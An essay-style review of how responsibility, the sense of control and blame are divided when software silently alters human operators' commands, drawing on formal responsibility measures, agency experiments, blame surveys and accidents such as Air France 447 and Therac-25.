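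*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to continuous movement. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's options, the robot scores 0.3 and the pedestrian keeps 0.7 of the responsibility for their own path.

The measure can also be adapted to a machine that restricts its own operator, by counting a movement as feasible if the machine will carry it out. If a forbidden zone blocks 3 of the 12 directions in which a surgeon could move an instrument, the zone scores 0.25 and the surgeon keeps 0.75. These scores are the same whether the surgeon pushes against the boundary or never goes near it, because the measure doesn't depend on what the surgeon does. On Frankfurt's reasoning, the boundary matters only if the surgeon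 pushes against it. The measure also gives every option equal weight, so a lane-keeper gets a low score if it blocks only a few steering angles, even if those are the ones the driver needs to avoid a ladder.

Two agents that block the same options can each receive a responsibility score of 0. This happens when they close in on a third agent from either side and leave it no way out, because each would have blocked it without the other. Chockler and Halpern's formula instead gives 1/2 to each of two individually sufficient causes. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by also computing scores for groups. In one scene, a robot and a pedestrian each score 0 for their effect on a second pedestrian, but together they remove two of that pedestrian's options. An algorithm then ranks the agents,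 giving a lower rank to those whose influence appears only in combination with higher-ranked agents. The same method would help with a surgical robot in which two separate safety functions forbid the same movement.

### Decisions made in turn

In most corrections, the operator gives a command and the software then acts on it, so the order of decisions matters. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) follows the path a series of decisions actually took. An agent is responsible for the outcome if, at some point on that path, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If no agent had such a strategy at any point on the path, there is a responsibility gap.

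*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a man who braked at a yellow light and was hit by the lorry behind him. Both drivers are responsible by this definition because each could have prevented the collision, the man by driving on and the lorry driver by braking. The man's intention to obey the law doesn't change this result, whereas George and colleagues' measure would take it into account through the expected move.

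*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example with two factories, either of which can cause harm by releasing its stored pollutant. If they decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that no harm occurs, so nobody is responsible if it does. If factory B decides second and factory A has held back, B can prevent the harm and is responsible if it releases its pollutant. But if A releases first, there is still a responsibility gap, because A couldn't have stopped B from polluting anyway and B decides too late to prevent the harm. Higher-order responsibility closes this gap by holding responsible whoever could have prevented the gap itself. Here that is A, because if it had held back, B would have been responsible for any harm.

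In shared control, the definition tends to assign responsibility to whoever acts last. A programmer who can reject a suggestion is responsible for what enters the file. A driver who can overpower a lane-keeping motor has a strategy that guarantees an outcome, even if she doesn't know that the motor is steering. An operator whose software can replace any command has no such strategy, so only the software could be responsible. If software can't bear responsibility, nobody does, unless the analysis also includes the manufacturer's earlier decision to let the software act last.

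Outcomes in real systems are rarely guaranteed. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses probabilities to examine how the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently. It also considers how agents should choose when they expect to be penalized for their responsibility, as when a vehicle weighs a faster journey against the risk of a collision.

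People's judgments of causation differ from the three measures. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the roles of a human and an AI system, so that each gave the same instruction or made the same decision as the other. The results fitted earlier findings that people see whoever carries out an action as more of a cause than whoever instructs it. In a silently corrected action, the machine carries out the action, but none of the three measures gives extra weight to that role.

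### Intent and knowledge

The three measures also give the same result whether a surgeon cuts a vessel on purpose or by a slip of the hand, as long as the movements and the alternatives are the same. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions. Their separate measure, the degree of blame, accounts for what a person believed before acting. It averages the person's degree of responsibility over all the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

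Suppose a driver sees a stationary lorry ahead and doesn't brake, because she is 95 per cent sure that the car will. The car fails to brake and hits the lorry. Her braking would have prevented the crash, so her degree of responsibility is 1. Her degree of blame is only 0.05, the probability she assigned to the car failing to brake. If the manual warned that the system misses half of all stationary vehicles, her degree of blame based on what she should have believed is 0.5. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether to use what she believed or what she should have believed. An operator who doesn't know that software alters her commands may have a degree of blame of 0 for an injury that a different command would have prevented.

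## Whether operators notice corrections and feel the result as theirs

Even if nobody tells an operator that software is altering her commands, she may notice that the machine is not doing quite what she commanded. In experiments, people sometimes detect small alterations but miss very large ones. They can also feel in control of a movement that software has changed. Psychologists call this feeling of controlling an action and its effects the sense of agency.

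### Two accounts of the feeling of control

According to the comparator account, when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the person will sense. She feels that she caused the event if the prediction matches what she then senses, and the feeling weakens if it doesn't. For example, if each key press turns a dot on a screen by 10°, someone who presses twice expects a turn of 20°, so a turn of 10° would feel wrong. Sato and Yasuda (2005), in *Illusion of sense of self-agency*, found that the feeling depended largely on the size of this discrepancy. On this account, a silent correction should make people feel less in control unless it is too small to detect.

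The rival account holds that people work out afterwards whether they were in control, using whatever evidence they have. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, participants kept their arms at their sides while someone standing behind them reached forward, so that the other person's arms appeared where their own would be. Participants who heard an instruction before each movement reported some control over these arms. They had sent no commands to their own muscles, so they had no prediction for the movement to match, as the comparator account requires.

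Operators can also treat success as evidence that they were in control. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes this "goal-directed inference": a person in control would reach the goal, I reached the goal, so I was in control. The reasoning is natural but unreliable, because software may have produced the success.

Many researchers now combine the two accounts. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews a theory called cue integration, in which people weigh each source of evidence by its reliability. Suppose a comparison of movements suggests a control rating of 4 out of 9, while success at the task suggests 8. If both are equally reliable, the combined rating is 6. If success is three times as reliable, the rating is 7. Help that improves performance should therefore increase people's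 sense of control most when they can't easily tell how the machine is responding to them.

### Ratings and judgments of time

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much in control they felt. Their answers reflect a considered judgment, which may differ from what they felt while acting. To study that feeling, psychologists often use intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

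One way to measure binding uses an on-screen clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds. Participants press a button when they like, hear a beep, and report where the hand was at the press or at the beep. Researchers compare these reports with those from trials with only a press or only a beep. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012), the beep came 250 milliseconds after the press. On average, participants placed the press about 7 milliseconds later and the beep about 36 milliseconds earlier than in the comparison trials, so the gap seemed about 43 milliseconds shorter. When they tapped their own arm instead of a button, it seemed 109 milliseconds shorter.

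The clock is impractical when people also have to watch a task, so researchers ask them to estimate the gap instead, which is quicker but less robust.

People's judgments about whether they caused an action can disagree with their time estimates. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people press a key, after which a computer said "left" or "right" and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. Participants either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar and let the computer choose at random. They mostly judged that they had caused the character's movement when they had chosen a winning direction, and that they had not when the computer chose. But in both versions they perceived the gap between their key press and the computer's voice as shortened, and not the gap between the voice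 and the movement.

The second gap began with the computer's voice rather than anything the participant did, so the lack of binding there is hard to interpret. Didion and colleagues also analysed the errors left after statistically adjusting for the length of the gap. Such an adjustment normally brings the average error to about zero, so it is better for comparing the two gaps than for showing that either seemed shorter than it was.

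### Typists who took credit for the computer's corrections

In 2010 the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump tested skilled typists with software that corrected about 45 per cent of their errors on the screen and inserted errors on 6 per cent of trials. Logan and Crump compared what the typists said about their typing with the speed of their keystrokes, since typists normally slow down just after a mistake.

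| What the typist did | What the screen showed | What the typist usually reported | What the fingers did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed the word correctly | Correct word | Correct | Kept their speed |
| Made an error | Error | Own error | Slowed |
| Made an error | Correct word | Correct | Slowed |
| Typed the word correctly | Error | Own error | Kept their speed |

In their reports, typists in Logan and Crump's study took credit for words the software had corrected and accepted blame for errors it had inserted, yet they slowed down only after errors they had made themselves. Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect mistakes in two ways, one based on what appears on the screen and the other on their keystrokes.

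This result fits both accounts of the sense of agency. As the comparator account would predict, the typists' fingers slowed after a keystroke that differed from the intended one, even when the screen looked right. Their reports look more like inferences from the outcome. The question of whether a typist "noticed" a correction therefore has no single answer, because part of the system that controls her typing registered the error while she sincerely reported that there was none.

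According to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, the researchers in the first experiment waited until the end to ask typists about the software. They first asked whether the typists had noticed anything about the kind of errors they made, then asked directly whether the computer might have corrected some words. About 20 per cent still reported nothing unusual. The direct question suggested the answer, so the other 80 per cent may not have noticed the corrections while typing.

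In the second experiment, typists judged each word as soon as they had typed it, which left less time to forget, but they still made the same mistakes about who had done what. In the third, Logan and Crump warned typists that the computer might insert or correct errors and asked them to say when it had. The warning helped them recognise inserted errors, but they still took credit for many of the computer's corrections, probably because a corrected word looks as the typist intended and so, unlike an unexpected error, gives her nothing to explain.

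The typists partly deserved the credit they took for corrected words. Someone who means to type "receive" but types "recieve" did intend the word that appears after the correction, even if she wrongly believes she typed it correctly. But typists also accepted the inserted errors as their own, although these matched neither what they had typed nor what they had intended.

### Feeling more in control with fewer commands obeyed

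Many machines need continuous steering, whereas typing a word takes only a second or two. In a 2015 experiment by Wen and colleagues, 17 students used the left and right arrow keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the software carried out every command. In the other half, once the dot was heading within 90° of the square, the software ignored any command that would turn it away. After each trial, the students rated how much they had controlled the dot, from 1 to 9.

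| Delay | Share of commands ignored with help | Control rating with help, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 31.5% | No significant difference |
| 400 milliseconds | 43.5% | Higher |
| 700 milliseconds | 50.4% | Higher |

At the longest delay, students felt more in control when half of their commands had no effect than when the dot responded to all of them. Only one of the 17 noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the target. The researchers had warned everyone that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but had not mentioned the help.

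The delay helps explain this. A person who sees no response for 700 milliseconds may press again and overshoot, and the software would then discard the extra press. The dot ends up closer to where she wanted it, and she is unlikely to work out which press had no effect.

Wen and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the help affected the ratings almost entirely by improving performance, as the goal-directed inference would predict. But performance can't fully explain the ratings, because the delay also mattered. Students with help and a 400-millisecond delay felt less in control than students with no help and a 100-millisecond delay, even though they performed about as well or better.

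In 2017 Inoue, Takeda and Kimura reported that people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being helped. Davis, Abbott and Stuart (2025), in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, cite this as evidence that assistance can still make people feel more in control even if they are told about it, at least when the unassisted system is hard to predict.

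Coyle and colleagues found that people felt the result was less their own once the help they received passed a certain level. In their second experiment, 24 people used a mouse to click on one of two targets while software pulled the pointer toward the nearer one. At the highest setting, the pointer went to the target even if the hand stopped moving. A beep followed each click, and participants estimated the gap between the two. They underestimated it by about 17 milliseconds with no help and 16 with mild help, but overestimated it by about 10 with medium help and 5 with high help.

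The change from mild to medium help was statistically significant, and Coyle and colleagues interpret it as a tipping point. Participants' comments suggest that they noticed even the mild help, so noticing a correction did not by itself reduce the feeling of control. The evidence for a tipping point is modest because the overall difference between the four levels was only borderline significant, and because participants judged the gap after the click, whereas the software altered the movement before it.

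### A robot arm that people could feel helping

The results for physical robots are less favourable. In an experiment by Collier and colleagues, 24 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a can under a linear blend. The robot was given the correct target, so it never steered towards the wrong object. After some of the attempts, participants rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Agreement fell as α, the robot's share of control, rose from 0 to 1, and the differences were clearest in the middle of the range.

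The arm took shorter paths at higher α, so performance improved as felt control fell. Across all the attempts, longer paths went with higher ratings of control, with a correlation of 0.52. Because α affected both the path and the ratings, this correlation doesn't mean that a longer path makes people feel more in control.

Participants also made pairs of attempts at different values of α and said which had involved more help, or whether the two were equal. Most answered correctly when the values differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1, most said the two were equal. If the robot's command points 40° away from the operator's, raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 turns the arm about 8° further, while raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 turns the arm only about 4° further.

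The participants were unusually well prepared to notice. Before the test, they had studied a diagram of how the blend works and practised with a dial that set α while a screen showed its current value. They then compared two attempts made one after the other, which an operator who has only ever used one setting cannot do. Even so, they got only three of the five comparisons right on average.

Most people accepted help even though it meant losing some control. Collier and colleagues let participants set α during 192 attempts to grasp objects. The average setting was near 0.5 in about 54 per cent of attempts, and in 20 per cent it was near 1. Participants turned the help off completely in fewer than 5 per cent. The dial started at 0.5 and most people never moved it during an attempt, so the 54 per cent figure may be weak evidence of what they wanted, but the other settings required a deliberate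 choice.

### Why help has opposite effects in different tasks

The delays explain part of the difference between the dot and the robot arm. When a machine responds late, people have trouble matching its movements to their commands and rely more on whether they succeeded. Collier and colleagues added no delay to the arm, so its operators could see straight away that it wasn't going where they directed it. But delay can't be the only reason, because at 100 milliseconds the dot's users could also follow its responses fairly well, and they lost nearly a third of their commands without feeling any less in control.

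The type of help probably also matters. The dot's software only discarded commands, so the user had asked for every turn the dot made. The robot arm moved in directions its operator had not chosen. An extra movement may be easier to notice than a missing one, especially when the missing one was a mistake. None of these experiments tested this directly by comparing the two types of help on the same task.

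Research on exoskeletons, motorised frames that a person wears, offers some support for this idea. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (2026), people adjusted a hip exoskeleton's help to their own liking. Their sense-of-agency score was still only 0.49 with that help, compared with 0.8 when the motors supplied no force. The help was fairly weak, peaking at about 17 per cent of the largest force the hip muscles produce when straightening the joint during walking. The same paper cites a reaching task in which help towards the right goal lowered the score by 0.08 and help towards the wrong goal lowered it by 0.2.

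Timing can make an added movement feel more like one's own. Davis and colleagues simulated a prosthetic gripper that people close by pulling a cable with their shoulder. Twenty people without limb differences tried to stop a virtual object from slipping while a robot also closed the gripper, between 0 and 600 milliseconds after the slip began. They could feel the robot's contribution through the cable. They felt more in control when the robot acted close to when they would have reacted themselves, and they still stopped the object faster than without help. This fits the comparator account, because the gripper closed when they expected it to.

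The robot's grip was strong enough to stop the object even if the person did nothing. In some trials, the person's grip would also have been enough on its own. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, the person's degree of responsibility in such a case would be 1/2. Participants rated statements including "I was responsible for stopping the object". A well-timed intervention can make people feel more responsible without increasing their contribution.

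A second dot experiment shows that attention matters too. In *The influence of performance on action-effect integration in sense of agency* (2017), Wen, Yamashita and Asama used nearly the same task, but asked people after every trial whether the dot had responded late. The software again ignored about 32 per cent of commands and improved performance. This time, the help made people feel less in control at most of the shorter delays and made no significant difference at 400 and 480 milliseconds. More than half of the participants noticed that some commands had failed while the dot was heading for the target.

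Wen and colleagues suggest that people who are looking for delays give more weight to what they see and less to how well they did. A simpler explanation is that the instructions changed what the rating meant. The researchers told participants to give a lower score if they noticed that some key presses had not worked, and a higher one if the dot obeyed every press, however late. Someone following these instructions would give a lower score when the software helped, even if she felt fully in control. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can notice ignored commands when they look for them than that they felt less in control.

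Whether people succeed also affects the time-based measures of agency. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people aimed at targets with a joystick while software took varying amounts of control. Binding weakened as the software's share grew, but only when people missed the target. In a flight simulator, by contrast, Berberian and colleagues found that more automation led people to give longer estimates of the gap between pressing a key and hearing the result, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. In that study, the software took over more of the decision as well as the movement, and at the highest level of automation the participant only watched.

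In more complex work, help that adjusts to operators may avoid reducing their sense of control. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a system that helped operators steer a robot with both hands and varied its help according to signs of their emotional state. Operators did not rate their control lower, but they were slightly less satisfied with the system than another group was with a different one, perhaps because its changing behaviour was somewhat unpredictable at first.

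### Help and overconfidence

A person who credits herself with the software's work may also misjudge what she could do alone. In *Harder Than You Think*, Fisher and Oppenheimer studied this in eight experiments with 2,440 people recruited online, using tasks that involved general knowledge, memory for recent events and problem solving. People judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it.

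Both conditions give people a chance to find out what they can do unaided. Someone who struggles with a question before a hint appears knows that she was stuck, but if the hint comes at once, she can easily believe that she was about to think of the answer. A programmer chooses to accept a suggestion by pressing a key, whereas a tremor filter acts immediately, without any decision by the surgeon. By this reasoning, silent corrections should be particularly likely to produce overconfidence, though Fisher and Oppenheimer tested mental tasks, not steering or surgery.

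Wen and colleagues suggested in their 2015 paper that automation which improves performance without the operator's awareness would probably strengthen the sense of agency. It may well do so, but if the operator then turns the help off or moves to a machine without it, her added confidence could lead her to attempt something beyond her skill. Davis and colleagues' timed assistance avoids part of this problem, because people felt in control even when they were aware of the robot's help and its benefits.

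### Feeling like the author and being the author

People can feel that they did something they didn't do. Logan and Crump's typists accepted errors that the computer had made, and Wegner's participants felt some control over another person's arms. People can also attribute their own actions to someone else. In *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own*, participants moved a cursor with a mouse while watching another person make similar movements, and they could attribute agency to that person despite knowing that they were controlling the cursor themselves.

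Time judgments are also prone to these errors. Limerick and colleagues describe a study by Obhi and Hall in which participants shared a task with a hidden partner, and either could cause a tone. Participants showed binding with a human partner whether or not they had caused the tone, but showed none with a computer partner, even when they knew they had caused it. If binding were a test of authorship, people sharing a task with a computer would not author even their own key presses.

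In ordinary life, feeling in control of a movement is still reasonable evidence of having made it unaided, because a movement that matches someone's intention is usually her own. Software that silently corrects an operator's movements weakens this evidence, and the more closely the corrected movement matches what she intended, the less her feeling helps to show whether a correction took place. Suppose operators feel in control of 90 per cent of their unaided movements and 85 per cent of corrected ones. If the two kinds are equally common, feeling in control of a particular movement raises the probability that it was unaided only from 50 to about 51 per cent.

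Losing the feeling of control can be more informative than keeping it, particularly if the loss leads the operator to check what the machine is doing. When half of her commands have no effect and she feels more in control than before, that feeling is a poor guide to how the machine responds to her. She may still get what she wants, but she is poorly prepared to step in if the software starts discarding commands she needs.

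Most of these measures also cover only movements and their effects, not who made the decision behind them. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) argues that research on the sense of agency has focused on physical acts and their outcomes and neglected decisions. An operator could feel in full control of a robot arm as it reaches for a cup, even though the software chose the cup. If she came to want that cup while the arm was moving, asking her whether the arm moved as she wanted would not reveal that the software had substituted its choice for hers.

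People can judge what they caused more accurately when they know how the system works. In the experiment by Didion and colleagues, participants knew that the arrow keys let them choose the direction and that the space bar did not, and their judgments of what they had caused closely matched that difference. A survey by Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), *Preserving Sense of Agency*, found a similar pattern. Twenty-one people rated how far they would feel in control of four imagined household robots. On a five-point scale, ratings were about 0.9 points lower for a robot that acted on its own after the user had taught it than for one they steered themselves. They were about 1.9 points lower for a robot that acted on its manufacturer's program and about 2 points lower for one that a hired operator steered.

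The survey respondents only imagined using the robots, so their answers show what they believe about control more than how it would feel. Those beliefs are still relevant to authorship. A robot that acts on its own can carry out choices its user made earlier, and one that obeys every joystick command can carry out a stranger's choices. To tell these cases apart, the user needs to know who set the robot's goals, and she can't learn that from how its movements feel.

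## Blame and moral responsibility under shared control

The typists in Logan and Crump's experiments blamed themselves for errors that software had inserted. After an accident, blame from other people matters more, and those people usually have even less information because they were not at the controls. Psychologists have studied how observers divide blame between a person and a machine, and philosophers have argued about how observers should divide it.

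### How observers divide the blame

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six colleagues describe five experiments in which Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a primary driver, who steered, and a secondary driver, who monitored the first and could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. A human driver with a machine as backup resembles Toyota's Guardian system, and the reverse resembles Tesla's Autopilot. Participants rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale, and in the first three experiments also rated how much each had caused the death.

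In some stories only the secondary driver made a mistake, by swerving into the pedestrian when the primary driver was on a safe course. People mainly blamed the secondary driver, and whether that driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. In the first experiment, the estimated score for blame and causation combined was about 83 for a machine that wrongly swerved and about 21 for a human who had been steering correctly. These stories come closest to a harmful correction, such as a lane-keeper resisting a driver who swerves around a ladder.

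In the other stories, the primary driver stayed on course toward the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Both made a mistake, and people blamed the human more.

| Experiment | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic story | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Basic story | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Story in the form of a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
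| 5. Same article, nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference came largely from leniency toward the machine. In the first experiment, a machine that filled both roles scored 68, while a machine that made the same mistake alongside a human scored 57.2 as the primary driver and 53.4 as the backup. Awad and Levine conclude that juries may be too easy on manufacturers, and that national safety rules may have to make up for it.

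All five experiments found a bias in the same direction, but its size varied. The fourth and fifth used the same kind of article, yet the gap shrank from 10.7 points among online workers to 2.6 in the representative sample. In that sample the human scored about 68.5 and the machine 65.9, so people blamed the machine nearly as much as the human.

Awad and Levine's stories left open how easily the human could have prevented the death. An online experiment published in 2022 addressed this. Each of its 250 participants read one of five versions of a story in which a car drives itself for a long time without trouble, then suddenly asks its driver to take over. She fails to, and the car crashes. In one version, she had been paying attention. In the other four, she had been distracted for either seconds or minutes, by using the entertainment system or by letting her mind wander.

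Participants rated a distracted driver about 31 points less aware of the situation than an attentive one, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to take control. But they held the distracted driver about 10 points more responsible, and their ratings of her ability to take control had no detectable effect on how much they blamed her. The car scored roughly 65 points lower than the driver, and its manufacturer roughly 56 points lower. Whether she had chosen to use the screen or had simply drifted off made no significant difference.

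The researchers argue that a driver should be held less responsible the less able she was to prevent the crash. I find it hard to apply that to the driver who was using the screen, because she made herself unable to prevent it. The argument is more convincing for the driver whose mind wandered, since supervising a machine for long periods tends to make people's minds wander. Many participants may not have known this, as 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. In their comments, participants often appealed to the driver's commitment, saying that she had chosen such a car and was supposed to supervise it.

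Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar tendency in office work. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications, with nothing to show which member was at fault. They divided responsibility between a human and a teammate, either another human or an AI system. The human's share was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI teammate, even when participants imagined being the human. In the experiment that tested why, the belief that AI has less autonomy statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted the second answer to fit the first.

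Other experiments found no such bias, or the opposite one. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports an experiment in which 198 participants blamed a machine more than a human for the same mistake when the car had only one driver. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied humans and machines that each acted autonomously, and their 628 participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm, whether it was the human or the machine.

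*People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, describes research led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University on cars whose drivers had to be ready to take over. People blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. This contradicts an explanation that would reconcile the results above, that people blame a human more when that person's job was to supervise the machine or work alongside it.

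Participants in Awad and Levine's experiments also knew what each driver had done, which witnesses to a silent correction would not. Someone who watches a car clip a ladder can't see the lane-keeper resisting the driver. Without a record of the motor's torque, the crash looks as though the driver steered too little, and witnesses could easily assign the machine's 83 points to her.

### The moral crumple zone

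*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares an operator who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator protects the technology, because people go on regarding the machine as sound and see the human as the faulty part.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission later described problems throughout the system, but it too concluded that the accident would have been minor "except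 for human failures".

Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. After ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers stopped overriding commands that could cause a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The controls gave neither pilot any feel of what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots' mistakes.

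In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal instead blamed the companies, convicting Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and reversing a 2023 acquittal. *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, in the aviation magazine Airways, reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and cited the known risk of sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the legal fight is expected to continue. The pilots' actions plainly contributed to the crash, so the court's phrase makes more sense as a judgment that better training and earlier replacement of the sensors would have prevented their mistakes than as a description of the cause.

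The backup driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 fits Elish's description more closely. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, as Billeaud and Snow reported in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*. She may have been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat.

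Elish herself offers a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't, so the technician gave another. Blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known about the malfunction, and that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault.

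Operators whose commands are silently altered are in much the same position as the Therac-25 technicians, or the Boeing 737 MAX pilots who had never heard of the software that could push the plane's nose down. The Therac-25 case suggests that such operators will escape blame once investigators find the alteration. Until then, they are the obvious suspects, and they can't cite the alteration in their defense because they don't know about it.

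Three famous accidents can't establish how often moral crumple zones occur. Elish's claim also needs a standard of deserved blame, because an operator absorbs too much blame only if the operator deserved less. The Flight 447 pilots had enough information to recover, as Elish acknowledges, though much about the cockpit made that information hard to use.

### Choosing to rely on a machine

Manufacturers often reply that people who choose to use automation accept responsibility for watching it. When Tesla released a version of its Autosteer feature in 2015, Elon Musk said drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but insisted that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". Many people seem to agree. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) found that people held users of driverless cars responsible because they expected users to foresee the consequences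 of using one, not because they thought users had more control over the driving.

This is partly right. A man who drives while exhausted can't brake after he falls asleep, but he deserves blame for setting out. Similarly, a driver who turns on lane-keeping and then reads a book is answerable for choosing to read, even if no one could have reacted in time to what happened next.

The argument depends on the choice being free and informed. Pilots don't choose their aircraft's software, and a test driver who objects to her role may lose her job. A surgeon who switches on a tremor filter accepts that it may occasionally remove a movement she meant to make, but not the risk of a forbidden zone that someone else set and nobody told her about. An operator's responsibility for the results of silent corrections therefore depends largely on whether she knew in advance what kinds of change the system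 makes, even if it doesn't report each one.

An operator's acceptance of responsibility does not reduce the manufacturer's. Two people can both be fully to blame for the same harm, for example when each knowingly leaves open a gate that either could have shut. But in one of Meier and colleagues' experiments, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. A manufacturer that stresses the driver's duty to supervise may therefore reduce the blame it receives without making its product any safer.

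### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that people deserve blame only for what they could control. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. If she has had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the failure, she isn't to blame for the damage. Many also require that the person knew what she was doing and what might come of it, or could have found out.

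Suppose the ladder that the car clipped flies up and injures a cyclist. The driver had no time to work out how hard to turn against the lane-keeping motor, so on both conditions she isn't to blame for the part of the swerve that the motor took away. She might still deserve blame for something earlier, such as driving too fast to see the ladder in time. The engineers who set the motor's strength had months to think about it and could have foreseen that drivers sometimes leave a lane for good reason.

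The same conditions can count against an operator when a correction works. A surgeon might carelessly jab an instrument toward the retina, where a forbidden zone silently stops it. She has injured no one, but she was just as careless as she would have been with the zone switched off. Philosophers call such cases moral luck, and they disagree about whether a lucky outcome should reduce a person's blame. Because the correction is silent, neither the surgeon nor her colleagues learn that she did anything wrong, so she has no reason to be more careful with the next patient.

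### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Such machines change their behaviour with experience, so their designers, owners and users cannot fully predict or control them. Blaming the machine also makes little sense. Matthias called the result a responsibility gap.

Robert Sparrow developed the argument in 2007 with the example of an autonomous weapon that decides, for reasons of its own, to bomb soldiers who are surrendering. Blaming its programmer or commander, he wrote, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. He also held that moral responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and that a machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. He concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

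John Danaher added in 2016 that people will look for someone to punish even when nobody deserves it, which he called a retribution gap. One danger is that they will blame an innocent person, much as Elish describes. Kneer and Christen collected responses to a version of Sparrow's story from 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In it, a general sends out an aircraft whose pilot, either a human or an AI system, bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI system morally responsible, and they partly excused the human who worked with it, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone. This may be because the general was far from the controls when the bomb fell.

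A silently altered command would create a responsibility gap only if neither the operator nor anyone at the manufacturer had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame. A tremor filter with a fixed threshold leaves no gap, because its engineers can calculate what it will do to any hand movement. A generative model that reshapes joystick commands is a better candidate, because the operator didn't know about the change and the designers couldn't have predicted that particular change.

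But they could have predicted that the model would sometimes be wrong, and somebody decided that it should act without telling the operator. Blame for that decision doesn't depend on foreseeing any single alteration. Sebastian Köhler and colleagues make the related argument that ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. A real gap might remain if the designers had tested the model thoroughly and the silence was reasonable, for example because constant notices about tiny changes would have distracted a surgeon. The harm would then be an accident, like the one with the wheel.

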